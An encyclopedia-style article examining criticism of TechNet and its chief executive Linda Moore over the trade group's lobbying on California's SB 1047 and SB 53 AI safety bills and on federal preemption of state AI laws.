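# Criticism of Linda Moore and TechNet over lobbying on AI safety bills

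## TechNet, Linda Moore and how a trade association speaks for its members

TechNet is a US trade association that lobbies governments on the shared interests of its members, the technology companies that fund it. Linda Moore has been its chief executive since 2014. AI safety advocates, legislators and journalists have criticized TechNet, or the wider tech lobby around it, for working against bills meant to reduce the dangers of AI. The dispute centers on three California bills. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have imposed safety duties on developers of frontier models, the most capable and expensive AI models of their time. SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. AB 1064, which Newsom vetoed in 2025, would have restricted companion chatbots for minors.

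Critics usually complain that AI companies favor safety rules in public while their trade associations fight those rules in the legislature. Many of these critics mean "the tech lobby" or one company, and few name Moore, so it matters exactly whom each accusation is about.

### Who belongs to TechNet

The IT History Society dates TechNet to 1997 and names the venture capitalist John Doerr, Jim Barksdale of Netscape and John Chambers of Cisco as founders. TechNet now has more than 100 member companies, which together employ over five million people, according to its *2026 State Policy Principles* (2025). CEO Update's *Moore tackles tough issues at TechNet as IT advances pose societal problems*, a profile from when TechNet had just under 100 members, listed the association itself as having a staff of 23 and revenue of $6.4 million for 2021.

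TechNet's reach into state capitals sets it apart from its rivals. It has ten offices, including one in Sacramento, and lobbies in all 50 states. Moore calls this the only such program in the tech industry. But Pluribus News' *How Big Tech leverages its influence in statehouses* counted at least a dozen tech trade groups active at the state level, many of them with overlapping members.

TechNet's *Member Announcements* show that OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, which all build large language models, have joined, as have several more specialized AI firms, such as ElevenLabs (synthetic voices) and Runway (video). CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, joined in spring 2026. The announcements do not show who has since left. The CEO Update profile also listed Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple as members. Senior lawyers from Google and Amazon sit on TechNet's Executive Council,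 alongside executives from smaller companies such as Box and Etsy. Mamoon Hamid, a partner at the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins, has been its chair since June 2026.

Only a handful of TechNet's hundred or so members train frontier AI models. Most are in very different businesses. Bumble runs dating apps, StubHub resells tickets, and the College Board administers school exams.

Axios reported in *TechNet's new members include chips, AI companies* (2024) that growing companies want such groups for support and to fight off bills they don't like. But the sociologist Lynette Spillman, who wrote a book on trade associations, told Pluribus News that no decisive evidence shows associations directly help their members' profits, and that big companies can join any number of them as cheap insurance. If she is right, membership is weak evidence of how much a company cares about any one bill.

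### From Democratic campaigns to TechNet

Moore, a Texan, came to the job from politics. She was field director of the Democratic Leadership Council, a centrist group that backed Bill Clinton, then worked in Clinton's White House and for Senator Evan Bayh of Indiana. She also worked on five presidential campaigns. When she was interviewing at TechNet, her sister asked what she knew about technology. Moore replied that the job was really about government advocacy, which she knew about.

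She told CEO Update that running an association well means running "a perpetual campaign for your industry". Her public statements are arguments on behalf of her members, and she presents them as such.

### Who sets the association's position

Moore also told CEO Update that all members have "the same vote", whether they are tiny startups or the largest company on the planet. She called TechNet "very much a democracy". Two other groups that lobby on tech bills, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress, told Pluribus News that their member companies have no vote on the groups' positions. NetChoice has a libertarian outlook and often sues states over tech laws. A former Google executive founded Chamber of Progress to make the industry's case to Democrats.

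Who is responsible for TechNet's positions depends on how its members decide them. If they decide by majority, with one vote each, OpenAI's vote counts for about one percent, the same as Bumble's. A company that voted for a position shares responsibility for it, while a company that lost the vote is responsible only for continuing to pay for lobbying it disagrees with. Outsiders can't tell how a company voted unless someone publishes the tally or the company speaks up.

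Where members have no vote, a company can truthfully say that it never chose the position, but it did choose to join the group, can see what the group does, and keeps paying. Its responsibility looks more like a donor's than a voter's. Meta describes its membership in outside groups in roughly this way, saying on a web page quoted by Pluribus News that it does "not always agree with every policy or position" they take.

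Moore's claim that members have equal votes is a decent reply to anyone who thinks the largest companies run TechNet, but it also makes it harder for those companies to say they had no part in what TechNet did. In the published interview, Moore didn't say whether members vote on individual bills, on the yearly policy principles or only on who leads the association. A company with a large policy staff can also do a lot to shape a position before anyone votes on it.

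### What a position on a bill means

In California, a bill's author is the legislator who carries it, and a sponsor is an outside group that backs the bill or helped draft it. In Congress, the sponsor is a legislator. A lobbying group can support a bill, oppose it, stay neutral or "oppose unless amended", which means it will fight the bill unless the author makes stated changes. This last position is formally weaker than outright opposition, but how much weaker depends on the changes. Asking for a definition to be fixed is ordinary bargaining, while a group that asks to delete the bill's main duty is in effect opposing the bill.

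An association's position can also change as a bill is revised. In 2025 Texas passed HB 149, a broad AI law that, among other things, prohibits AI systems intended to encourage self-harm. TechNet described itself as "ultimately neutral" on the bill, with some remaining requests for clarity, in *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Artificial Intelligence*, a slide deck for New Mexico legislators. A tally of TechNet's record should therefore include both its first and last positions on each bill.

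Preemption means that a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. A preemptive federal AI law could cancel rules that states had already passed.

### Moore's case against broad state AI laws

Moore set out her general argument in a May 2024 interview with the news site Semafor, *As states take on AI, tech’s top lobbyist fights back* (Albergotti, 2024). TechNet was then tracking more than 420 state bills on AI. Many of them dealt with government use of AI or set up study committees, and Moore did not object to these. She even saw "a lot of merit" in a fairly broad Connecticut bill, whose author her team had worked with for two years. She objected to what she called comprehensive regulatory regimes. Her example was SB 1047, which she called "the Wiener bill" after its author, State Senator Scott Wiener.

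Her main argument was that a patchwork of state AI laws burdens companies and that one national law should replace it. She had already made the same case about privacy, telling CEO Update that a federal privacy law without preemption would just be the 51st standard. It's a reasonable worry for a company that ships one product to the whole country. But as Albergotti observed when introducing the interview, Congress was talking a lot about AI and doing little to regulate it. While that lasts, defeating a state bill doesn't produce a national rule and leaves companies with whatever law already applies. TechNet has continued to make the argument. Preemption is a central request in *Artificial Intelligence*, its federal policy agenda from January 2026, and Moore warned of a patchwork again that June when she welcomed a draft federal bill.

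Moore then told Albergotti that reporting and scrutiny requirements a large, established company "could probably handle" would drive a small one out of business or out of the state. She added a warning for California in particular, where tech companies' profits help pay for an expensive progressive government and some large companies had already left for Texas and elsewhere.

The strength of the small-firm argument depends almost entirely on whom a bill covers. It is strong if startups must file the reports, but if the duties fall only on the few companies that train frontier models, the argument has to be indirect, for example that rules on large developers will make their models less useful to the small firms that build on them. TechNet makes an indirect argument of this sort in its federal agenda, where it opposes any "shutdown" requirement for AI systems on the ground that this would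 discourage "downstream innovation". That may be true, but it's a prediction about how developers and their customers would react, and it needs more evidence than the fact that paperwork costs money. And if large companies can handle reporting duties, as Moore concedes, the cost of those duties is a poor reason for large companies to fight them.

Moore's last argument was that AI companies already police themselves. She said they had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House and then gone beyond what the government asked. But a company can drop a voluntary commitment without breaking any law, which safety bills are usually meant to change. In its state policy principles, TechNet similarly asks legislators to rely on self-certification "wherever possible" and to avoid mandating outside audits of risk assessments. In its federal agenda, it calls mandatory independent audits premature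 because technical standards for them don't exist yet and a badly designed audit could leak trade secrets or give inaccurate results. This concern has some merit, since an audit without an agreed standard can reassure people falsely. But waiting means that developers keep checking their own work until somebody writes the standards.

TechNet also makes its case to the public through AI for America, a campaign that it started in 2023 and that Albergotti put at $25 million. The campaign promotes the benefits of AI through coalition building, advocacy, social media and traditional media. Moore said that it also tells policymakers and the public about the safety measures companies have adopted. The budget is nearly four times TechNet's whole revenue in 2021. Albergotti didn't report who paid for it or over how many years, which would help to show whose priorities TechNet was advancing. When he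 asked whether the number of state bills meant that lawmakers hadn't been receptive, Moore replied that the campaign was "just one part of it" and that many of the bills were attempts to learn about AI.

### The narrower bills that TechNet supports

TechNet supports some regulation of AI, though Katie Paul, who directs the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, told Pluribus News that tech trade groups all oppose any form of tech regulation, whatever their political branding. Moore told Albergotti that TechNet was "very much supportive" of work on bills about deepfakes, impersonation and sexually explicit material, especially where minors are involved. TechNet's state principles back penalties for people who create and share intimate images without consent.

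Still, the same principles would put liability for deepfakes on the person who makes or spreads them and protect the developer of the tool. They would place any duty to disclose election deepfakes on the candidate or sponsor of the material. The four AI bills in Congress that TechNet's federal agenda endorses would fund research computing, help small businesses adopt AI, improve access to government data and coordinate federal strategy. As TechNet describes them, none would place a safety duty on a company that develops AI models. Paul's claim is too strong, but TechNet most readily supports AI laws that bind somebody other than the developer. A partial exception is a 2026 federal bill on testing AI models for security risks, which TechNet welcomed.

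### Three charges, and the evidence each would need

Critics tend to run three accusations together. They are separate, and any one of them could be true while the others are false.

Critics charge that TechNet speaks for large AI companies. The best evidence would be what each member pays, who drafted a letter and how the vote went, but outsiders rarely see any of this. The next best evidence is how TechNet responds to a bill that affects only the largest developers. If most members have nothing directly at stake and TechNet fights the bill hard anyway, the push probably came from the few that do, although startups that build on those developers' models might also have worried. A case where TechNet took a position that helped its small members and hurt its large ones would be evidence against the charge.

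TechNet will go to court to support a single AI developer. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a contract dispute, and TechNet and three similar groups, filing as Industry Trade Associations (2026), asked a judge to block the designation. When the court ruled for Anthropic in August, Moore welcomed the decision. But the groups based their argument on the interests of all their members that sell to the government, and they expressly took no view on any AI safety restriction. The case doesn't show that Anthropic directs TechNet.

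Critics say this arrangement keeps the companies out of view. Maggie O'Neil, a Maine legislator whose privacy bill failed against a broad business coalition, told Pluribus News that she very rarely heard directly from Facebook, Google or Amazon, and that organizations lobbied on their behalf. She didn't name TechNet, but critics have this kind of experience in mind. TechNet publishes its member list and put its own name to the Anthropic brief, but the list doesn't show which members wanted a particular bill defeated. To support the charge, a critic would need to show that companies with a stake in a bill stayed publicly silent while the association lobbied on it, or that advertisements and letters left out who was behind them. The charge doesn't apply to a company that files its own letter on the bill.

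People often claim on weak grounds that members' public support for safety conflicts with TechNet's lobbying. A company can sincerely want AI regulation and still think a given bill is bad, so a general statement in favor of "guardrails" alongside a letter opposing one bill is weak evidence of a conflict. Moore herself told CEO Update that guardrails are "important and needed". A real conflict requires that the company endorse a specific rule, that TechNet oppose the same rule at about the same time, and that the company remain a member without objecting. Mandatory outside audits would be a good test, since TechNet has opposed them in writing. If a member publicly backs a bill that TechNet is fighting, the charge of hypocrisy against that company is much weaker, though critics can still ask why it keeps paying dues.

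## SB 1047 and Anthropic's entry into TechNet in 2024

SB 1047 is a good test of the charges against TechNet because the bill put its main duties on a few companies, several of which took their own public positions on it. Wiener introduced it in February 2024. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a nonprofit that organizes young people around the harms of AI.

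### What the bill required

The bill applied to developers of "covered models". The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), defined these as models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and used computing power costing more than $100 million. A company could also become responsible for a model by fine-tuning somebody else's (training it further on new data), but only if this took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. In June the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that the most advanced models had used roughly a tenth of the computing power needed to qualify, which would mean that the bill covered no existing model.

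Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, build the ability to shut it down, and write and publish a safety protocol explaining how the developer would test for "critical harm". This included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. They would have had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and required operators of very large computing clusters to identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

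The attorney general could have sought a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 percent for a repeat violation, but only if the violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the fine for a first violation would have been at most about $10 million, though a court could also have awarded damages.

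The Senate passed an early version of SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 in May. The Assembly approved the amended bill on August 28, by 41 votes to 9 according to Ghaffary (2024), and the Senate gave final approval the next day. Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

### The letters that TechNet signed

TechNet joined a coalition of business groups in three letters against SB 1047, all sent by Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce. Dylan Hoffman signed the first two for TechNet, and Moore's name appears on none of the three. The first letter, published by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024), went to the Senate Judiciary Committee on March 26. Its eight signatories opposed the bill outright.

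The groups wrote that the safety of frontier models was "appropriately being addressed at the federal level", where the National Institute of Standards and Technology was working on guidelines for testing large models, and that a state law would only add to the regulatory patchwork. They also objected that the bill regulated the technology instead of its high-risk uses, and that size is a poor measure of danger, since a small model built for malicious purposes can do more harm than a large one built responsibly. They argued that developers would be liable for what others did with their models, which would discourage them from releasing models as open source, free for anyone to download and modify. The groups also described a catch-22 in which developers would have to determine that a model was safe before training it, although they could only find out by training and testing it.

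Some of these objections were good. In March the bill also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations, with no minimum cost, so it could have reached much cheaper models as training methods improved. By June, legislators had added the $100 million floor. The Assembly committee quoted the catch-22 complaint in its analysis and deleted the provision that had prompted it. The committee also limited the shutdown duty to models the developer controls, which left out copies other people had downloaded. Later amendments removed the threat of perjury charges over safety certifications.

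None of this changed the coalition's position. In the second letter, dated May 8, ten groups told the Senate Appropriations Committee that the central amendment had changed only the bill's terminology and that a new provision for punitive damages made the bill worse (Software and Information Industry Association [SIIA], 2024). On September 6, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024), TechNet and twelve other groups asked Newsom to veto the bill. They acknowledged that amendments had touched on perjury but wrote that "there was no fixing this bill", and they offered to support an executive order or a different bill the following year. In June, TechNet had registered plain opposition, while BSA, another software trade group, had registered the softer position of "oppose unless amended".

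TechNet did not sign a separate veto letter that Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) announced on August 28. The letter's eight signatories, including NetChoice, called the harms in the bill "theoretical". Chamber of Progress also derided the bill as "based on science fiction fantasies", according to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. TechNet's September letter was more polite, but its signatories similarly wrote that the threats "in no way appear to be imminent".

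### Would the bill have hurt small firms?

A heading in the September letter read that SB 1047 "is not limited to large developers". This is close to false as a description of who would have had to write protocols and hire auditors. Those requirements would have applied to a startup only if it spent more than $100 million on computing power to train one model, or more than $10 million to fine-tune one. The Assembly committee had already concluded that the bill did not create "exorbitant costs for startups".

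Under that heading, though, the groups made a different argument, about startups that build on other companies' models. Meta gave the fullest version, as The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* reported. Meta argued that if developers feared liability for everything people did with their code, they would stop releasing it, and startups would lose a cheap foundation for their own products.

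The committee favored the bill, but its analysis partly supports this argument. Under the June version, the original developer remained responsible for a model that someone else had fine-tuned with up to nearly a third of the computing power used to train the original. The committee wasn't sure that any developcould guarantee safety across that much fine-tuning, because OpenAI had found that a model's behavior begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples. A company can watch for such changes and intervene if it keeps the model on its own servers, but not after it has let the public download the model.

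The legislature then softened the standard. The June version had required "reasonable assurance" from developers, but the final bill required "reasonable care" and excluded harms to which the model had not materially contributed. In September the coalition was still exaggerating the bill's demands, telling Newsom that developers would have to guarantee against misuse by third parties. It compared them to an engine maker held automatically liable for any dangerous car that someone builds around the engine.

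The small-firm argument therefore depends on a forecast that Meta, or some other company able to spend $100 million on a training run, would have stopped releasing its best models. That might have happened, but Meta was lobbying against the bill and had an incentive to predict the worst. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, told The Markup that if the bill passed, foreign open-source models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. The best open models are now Chinese, even though SB 1047 did not become law.

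### Anthropic joins

By June 2024 TechNet had announced Anthropic as a new member, along with the payments company Block, the pet-care marketplace Rover and the venture fund SV Angel. Moore said in the announcement that she looked forward to advancing "policies that help the U.S. win the next era of innovation". She didn't mention SB 1047, which TechNet already opposed.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #37* listed Anthropic's entry into TechNet among several moves that raised questions about the company's support for safety policy. Another was a newsletter in which Anthropic's policy chief, Jack Clark, had apparently argued against key proposals for regulation. The Center for AI Safety had an interest in SB 1047, since its lobbying arm was one of the bill's sponsors, but it described TechNet's position accurately.

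In *What is up with Anthropic’s public communications?*, a commenter on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, asked Anthropic to explain "why it is joining groups that oppose SB 1047" and why its policy team seemed to want little beyond voluntary commitments and optional testing. The commenter credited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, though, with asking the Senate in 2023 for laws that would require models to pass certain standards before release.

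In a comment under the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, a reader answered the first criticism by writing that membership in TechNet "does not imply or require that you endorse all of its policy stances". The reader added that Clark had supported other regulations in the same essay. The point about membership is right, but it doesn't answer the LessWrong commenter, who had asked why Anthropic joined.

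Anthropic's letters on the bill are better evidence of its position, though neither mentions TechNet. On July 23, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it would support SB 1047 if legislators made a long list of changes. Like the coalition, Anthropic wanted to delete the proposed Frontier Model Division (a new state regulator), the references to perjury and the rules on identifying cloud customers. It also wanted to extend the deadline for incident reports from 72 hours to 15 days, and to stop the state from penalizing companies over the content of their safety protocols before any harm had occurred.

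Anthropic and the coalition differed most over liability. The coalition wanted liability to rest with the user who meant to do harm. Anthropic proposed that developers should share it if their safety protocols fell short of best practice and this contributed to a catastrophe. It conceded that no court would blame a laptop maker for a terrorist's use of a laptop, because the maker has no realistic way to prevent it. But it argued that AI models are different because developers can train them not to take part in destructive acts. This directly answers the engine comparison that the coalition later used in September.

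The legislature made many of the changes in August. In a letter to Newsom on August 21, Anthropic (2024) described the result as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". Amodei, who signed the letter, wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though Anthropic was not certain of this. He still had concerns about audits, whistleblower rules and the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred. But he wrote that the compliance burden looked feasible for companies like Anthropic and that the bill would largely exempt smaller ones. He added that the federal government might in theory be best placed to handle national security risks, but he doubted Congress would act in time.

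Sixteen days later TechNet signed the letter to Newsom that contradicted each of these points. The signatories also noted that many of their members had supported the White House's voluntary safety commitments. Anthropic was among the companies that had made those commitments, so the coalition was using a safety record Anthropic had helped build to argue against a bill that Anthropic thought was probably worth having.

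The criticism of Anthropic was stronger in June than in September. In June, Anthropic had joined TechNet, which was fighting the bill, but had not yet published its own position. By September it had contradicted TechNet in a signed letter to the governor, so it was not using TechNet to hide its view. The letter did not formally endorse SB 1047, though Anthropic did formally endorse SB 53 a year later (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic has also shown that it will leave an association over a policy dispute, as it quit a different one over chip exports in 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

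### "Not this regulation"

The journalist Garrison Lovely (2024) extended the criticism to the whole industry in *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, published in *The Nation* in August. He wrote that the leaders of AI companies had called for regulation and warned of human extinction. Now that a legislature was about to regulate them, he argued, they and their industry groups said it was too soon or that they wanted some other regulation. Lovely named TechNet and noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were members. He added that some companies were letting trade associations speak for them. His harshest accusation was that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had lied about the bill.

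OpenAI fits his description best. TechNet had opposed the bill since March, while OpenAI took no public position until August, when it told Wiener that serious AI risks were a matter for the federal government. In June, the Assembly committee's list of registered opponents included many trade associations but no AI developer. For five months, a legislator would have heard the case against the bill from TechNet and nothing in public from OpenAI, though this doesn't prove that OpenAI asked TechNet to speak for it. The description doesn't fit Google and Meta, which wrote to legislators under their own names.

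The large members did not all agree either. A Microsoft lobbyist told Lovely that the company was officially neutral but preferred a national law. Lovely called Anthropic's July letter the nearest thing to industry support, though a researcher at a top AI company told him that colleagues working on safety were annoyed with it. TechNet fought hard against a bill that put direct duties on very few of its members, as one would expect if it spoke for large AI companies. But its position matched the views of only some of those companies and went against the stated view of at least one other.

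Lovely argued that the federal rules the industry preferred had no realistic chance of being adopted. Republicans had promised to block meaningful legislation and to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, which was the source of the federal standards that TechNet wanted California to wait for. In its September letter, the coalition asked Newsom not to let the "unknown outcomes of upcoming elections" rush him, since California could always act the next year. Donald Trump won the election and revoked the order in January 2025. The coalition had relied too much on a federal effort that one election could undo, but it was right that California would get another chance. The state passed SB 53 that year.

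Wiener had heard the demand for federal action before, while carrying California's net neutrality bill. Obsolete's *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations* reports that he told Lovely telecom and cable companies had kept insisting on a federal solution. He said they were "the same corporate actors that are making it impossible for Congress to" provide one. Wiener was describing telecom and cable companies, and applying his criticism to TechNet would require evidence that TechNet or its members had obstructed a federal AI safety law. Lovely's reporting on SB 1047 doesn't provide that evidence. Wiener's more modest claim that he had no confidence Congress would act didn't require it, and Anthropic had reached much the same conclusion.

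### The veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) accepted some of the coalition's arguments and rejected its main one. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. The coalition had made both points in March. But he disagreed with people who thought California had no role, writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. He also did not repeat the claim that the bill reached beyond large developers, and his own complaint about its scope was nearly the opposite.

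This overlap is weak evidence that TechNet changed Newsom's mind. Pluribus News counted more than 150 opponents of the bill, including members of Congress and the mayor of San Francisco, and fewer than a third as many supporters. Newsom also had doubts well before September. At a symposium earlier that year, he warned against overregulating and chasing "a shiny object", a remark the coalition quoted in its request for a veto.

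Senator Scott Wiener said in his office's response, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". He added that Newsom's office had not raised its objections while there was still time to amend the bill. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, blamed the "deep pocketed tech industry". Neither named TechNet or Moore.

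## SB 53, the call for one federal law, and members who disagreed

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Chayes of UC Berkeley led the group, which published its final report in June 2025. Wiener based SB 53 on the report's recommendations, and Newsom signed the bill that September. TechNet and its allies had told Newsom in 2024 that they could support a different bill the following year.

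### From promises to duties

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had made voluntary commitments to test their models and adopt safety protocols. Senator Scott Wiener's office wrote in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision* that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments".

The law's main duties apply to companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each company must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does to reduce the risk, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. A catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the bill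 doesn't set any standard that the framework must meet. But once a company has published its framework, it must follow it or face fines of up to $1 million per violation.

Under SB 53, a developer can write a vague framework, or weaken a strict one, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But it can't quietly drop a safety practice that it still advertises. Anthropic thought this mattered because, without the law, developers of increasingly powerful models might cut back their safety programs to compete.

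Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk. The largest developers must regularly send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees who report catastrophic risks.

Moore had argued in 2024 that AI companies already policed themselves. If so, a law that mostly holds them to their own published rules should add little to their burden. Anthropic made a similar point in its endorsement, writing that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. Opponents of SB 53 therefore had to object to its details.

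### What TechNet wanted changed

TechNet concentrated on the bill's details. On September 11, 2025, the Assembly committee listed it as "oppose unless amended", along with CCIA and the California Chamber of Commerce. Chamber of Progress, the Consumer Technology Association and three other business groups opposed the bill outright. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the September 5 amendments. That doesn't apply to TechNet, which wrote a joint letter with CCIA and the Chamber of Commerce in which they discussed those amendments, thanked Wiener for them and asked for more.

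Legislators had already made several concessions. In July the committee had added a requirement for annual outside audits, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow, according to its earlier analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025). By September legislators had removed the audits and contractors' whistleblower protection. They had also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The committee attributed these changes to "opposition concerns" but did not say which opponent had asked for which change. Removing the audits suited TechNet, which opposes making them mandatory.

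The three groups still had several requests, including that the bill say a developer isn't responsible for a model after an unrelated company has substantially modified it. This is a narrower version of their complaint about SB 1047, and a reasonable thing to clarify.

The groups also wanted more protection for sensitive information. They called the quarterly summaries of internal risks unnecessary and warned that hackers or foreign governments might steal them from the state. The bill already exempted the summaries from public records requests and limited access to officials who needed them. It also let developers redact trade secrets from the documents they published. The groups objected to having to justify those redactions, but without a justification, nobody outside the company could tell whether it was protecting a trade secret or hiding something embarrassing.

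They complained that the bill "imposes a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error". That was misleading, since $1 million was the maximum and the amount depended on the violation's severity. They asked for at least 60 days to fix a violation before facing a penalty. They also wanted more flexibility on the 15-day deadline because a company might not know all the facts by then, though the bill already allowed a company to amend its report later.

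Finally, they argued that existing law was enough to protect whistleblowers. But the laws they cited mostly cover violations of the law and unsafe working conditions. Newsom's experts had pointed out that a company could do something dangerous, such as releasing a model in breach of its own safety policy, without breaking any law.

None of these requests would have removed the duty to publish a framework or report incidents. The groups seemed to want the whistleblower section removed, but otherwise TechNet was negotiating changes to the bill rather than trying to defeat it. In 2024, by contrast, it had told Newsom that SB 1047 couldn't be fixed.

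### A complaint about sparing small companies

The groups, including TechNet, first asked that the bill focus on "model risk, not developer size." They objected that its main duties did not apply to developers with less than $500 million in revenue. This was their most surprising request, because the bill imposed reporting requirements and Moore had warned a year earlier about the burden of such requirements on small companies.

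Like TechNet, Newsom's experts had advised against thresholds based on the size of the developer, because a small company can build a risky model. Their example, which the letter repeated, was the Chinese company DeepSeek. The example fit SB 53 poorly, since DeepSeek was known for training good models with relatively little computing power, and the bill would have excluded any model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, whatever its developer's revenue. Smaller frontier developers also weren't fully exempt, since they had to report incidents and publish basic information about each model.

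TechNet's request to extend the full duties to less wealthy developers is still evidence about whose interests it was serving. The change would not have helped startups, but large developers would have gained if their smaller rivals bore the same costs. TechNet may have been sincere about safety in the letter, but the request is hard to reconcile with the claim that it fights these bills to protect small firms. Anthropic, which the law covers, instead praised the exemptions for startups.

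### Where the members stood

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, three days before the committee recorded TechNet's position. OpenAI opposed the bill. After the legislature passed it, Meta said the bill was a step in the right direction with room for improvement.

Anthropic and TechNet also wanted to move the bill in opposite directions. Anthropic said future rules should require developers to give more detail about their tests and safeguards, and that regulators should be able to update the rules as the technology changed. It worried that the computing threshold might miss some powerful models. TechNet shared the worry about missing dangerous models, but most of its other requests would have reduced disclosure or weakened enforcement.

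TechNet's members were divided, and "oppose unless amended" looks like the kind of compromise a trade association might reach. The position was milder than OpenAI's, and it conflicted with Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53, which didn't mention TechNet. Both companies had made their views public, so TechNet's position doesn't show that either was using the association to hide them.

The same split appeared over preemption in 2025, when OpenAI, Google, Meta, TechNet and CCIA supported limits on state AI laws and Anthropic opposed them. Some AI safety advocates suspect that AI companies are more hostile to regulation in private than in public. They may be right, but public letters and endorsements can't confirm it.

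### How much of a patchwork is there?

State laws on frontier models differ. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, while New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, gave them 72 hours and set fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. In 2026 Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier models, according to the law firm Mintz's newsletter, *AI Washington Report July 2026 Edition* (2026).

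But a company can obey all of these rules at once. If it reports every incident within 72 hours, it also meets California's deadline, and an audit for Illinois doesn't break any rule in California. Complying with all of them costs money, but probably not much for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The patchwork argument would be much stronger if one state required something that another prohibited.

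SB 53 also allows California's Office of Emergency Services to designate federal rules that are at least as strict as the bill's, so that a developer could comply with the state law by following them. Anthropic, too, would have preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state laws, but wrote that AI progress "won’t wait for consensus in Washington".

### TechNet's record on federal proposals

TechNet's argument is most convincing if it supports a national law that would actually bind frontier developers. Several federal proposals have tested this.

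Senator Ted Cruz of Texas released a framework for AI policy in the same week that TechNet's position on SB 53 was recorded in Sacramento. Alongside it he introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for temporary waivers from federal regulations. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz’s AI Framework* has 25 names, including TechNet, Meta, Microsoft and Andreessen Horowitz, but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. In a TechNet statement that called for standards to "remove barriers to innovation, and promote accountability and transparency", Moore thanked Cruz for his leadership. The waivers, however, would relax existing rules and wouldn't give frontier developers any new safety duties.

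Moore was more specific in TechNet's response to President Trump's legislative framework. She asked Congress to concentrate on high-risk uses and national security, to have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develop standards for trustworthy AI, and to avoid a patchwork of conflicting state laws. NIST isn't a regulator, and companies can ignore its standards unless another law makes them binding. Moore didn't ask for such a law, although she said that federal policy should protect consumers and workers.

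In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks much like those in SB 53, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Violations could cost up to $1 million per day. In exchange, the draft would block states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, though they could still regulate how people use them. Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general could still enforce the standards.

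The draft was close to what TechNet said it wanted, a single national rule in place of several state ones. Moore responded warmly but didn't endorse it, saying in a TechNet statement that it "should help advance the long-overdue conversation in Congress" and that Americans rightly wanted safeguards, transparency and accountability. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported opposition from other industry groups, as well as from labor and civil society.

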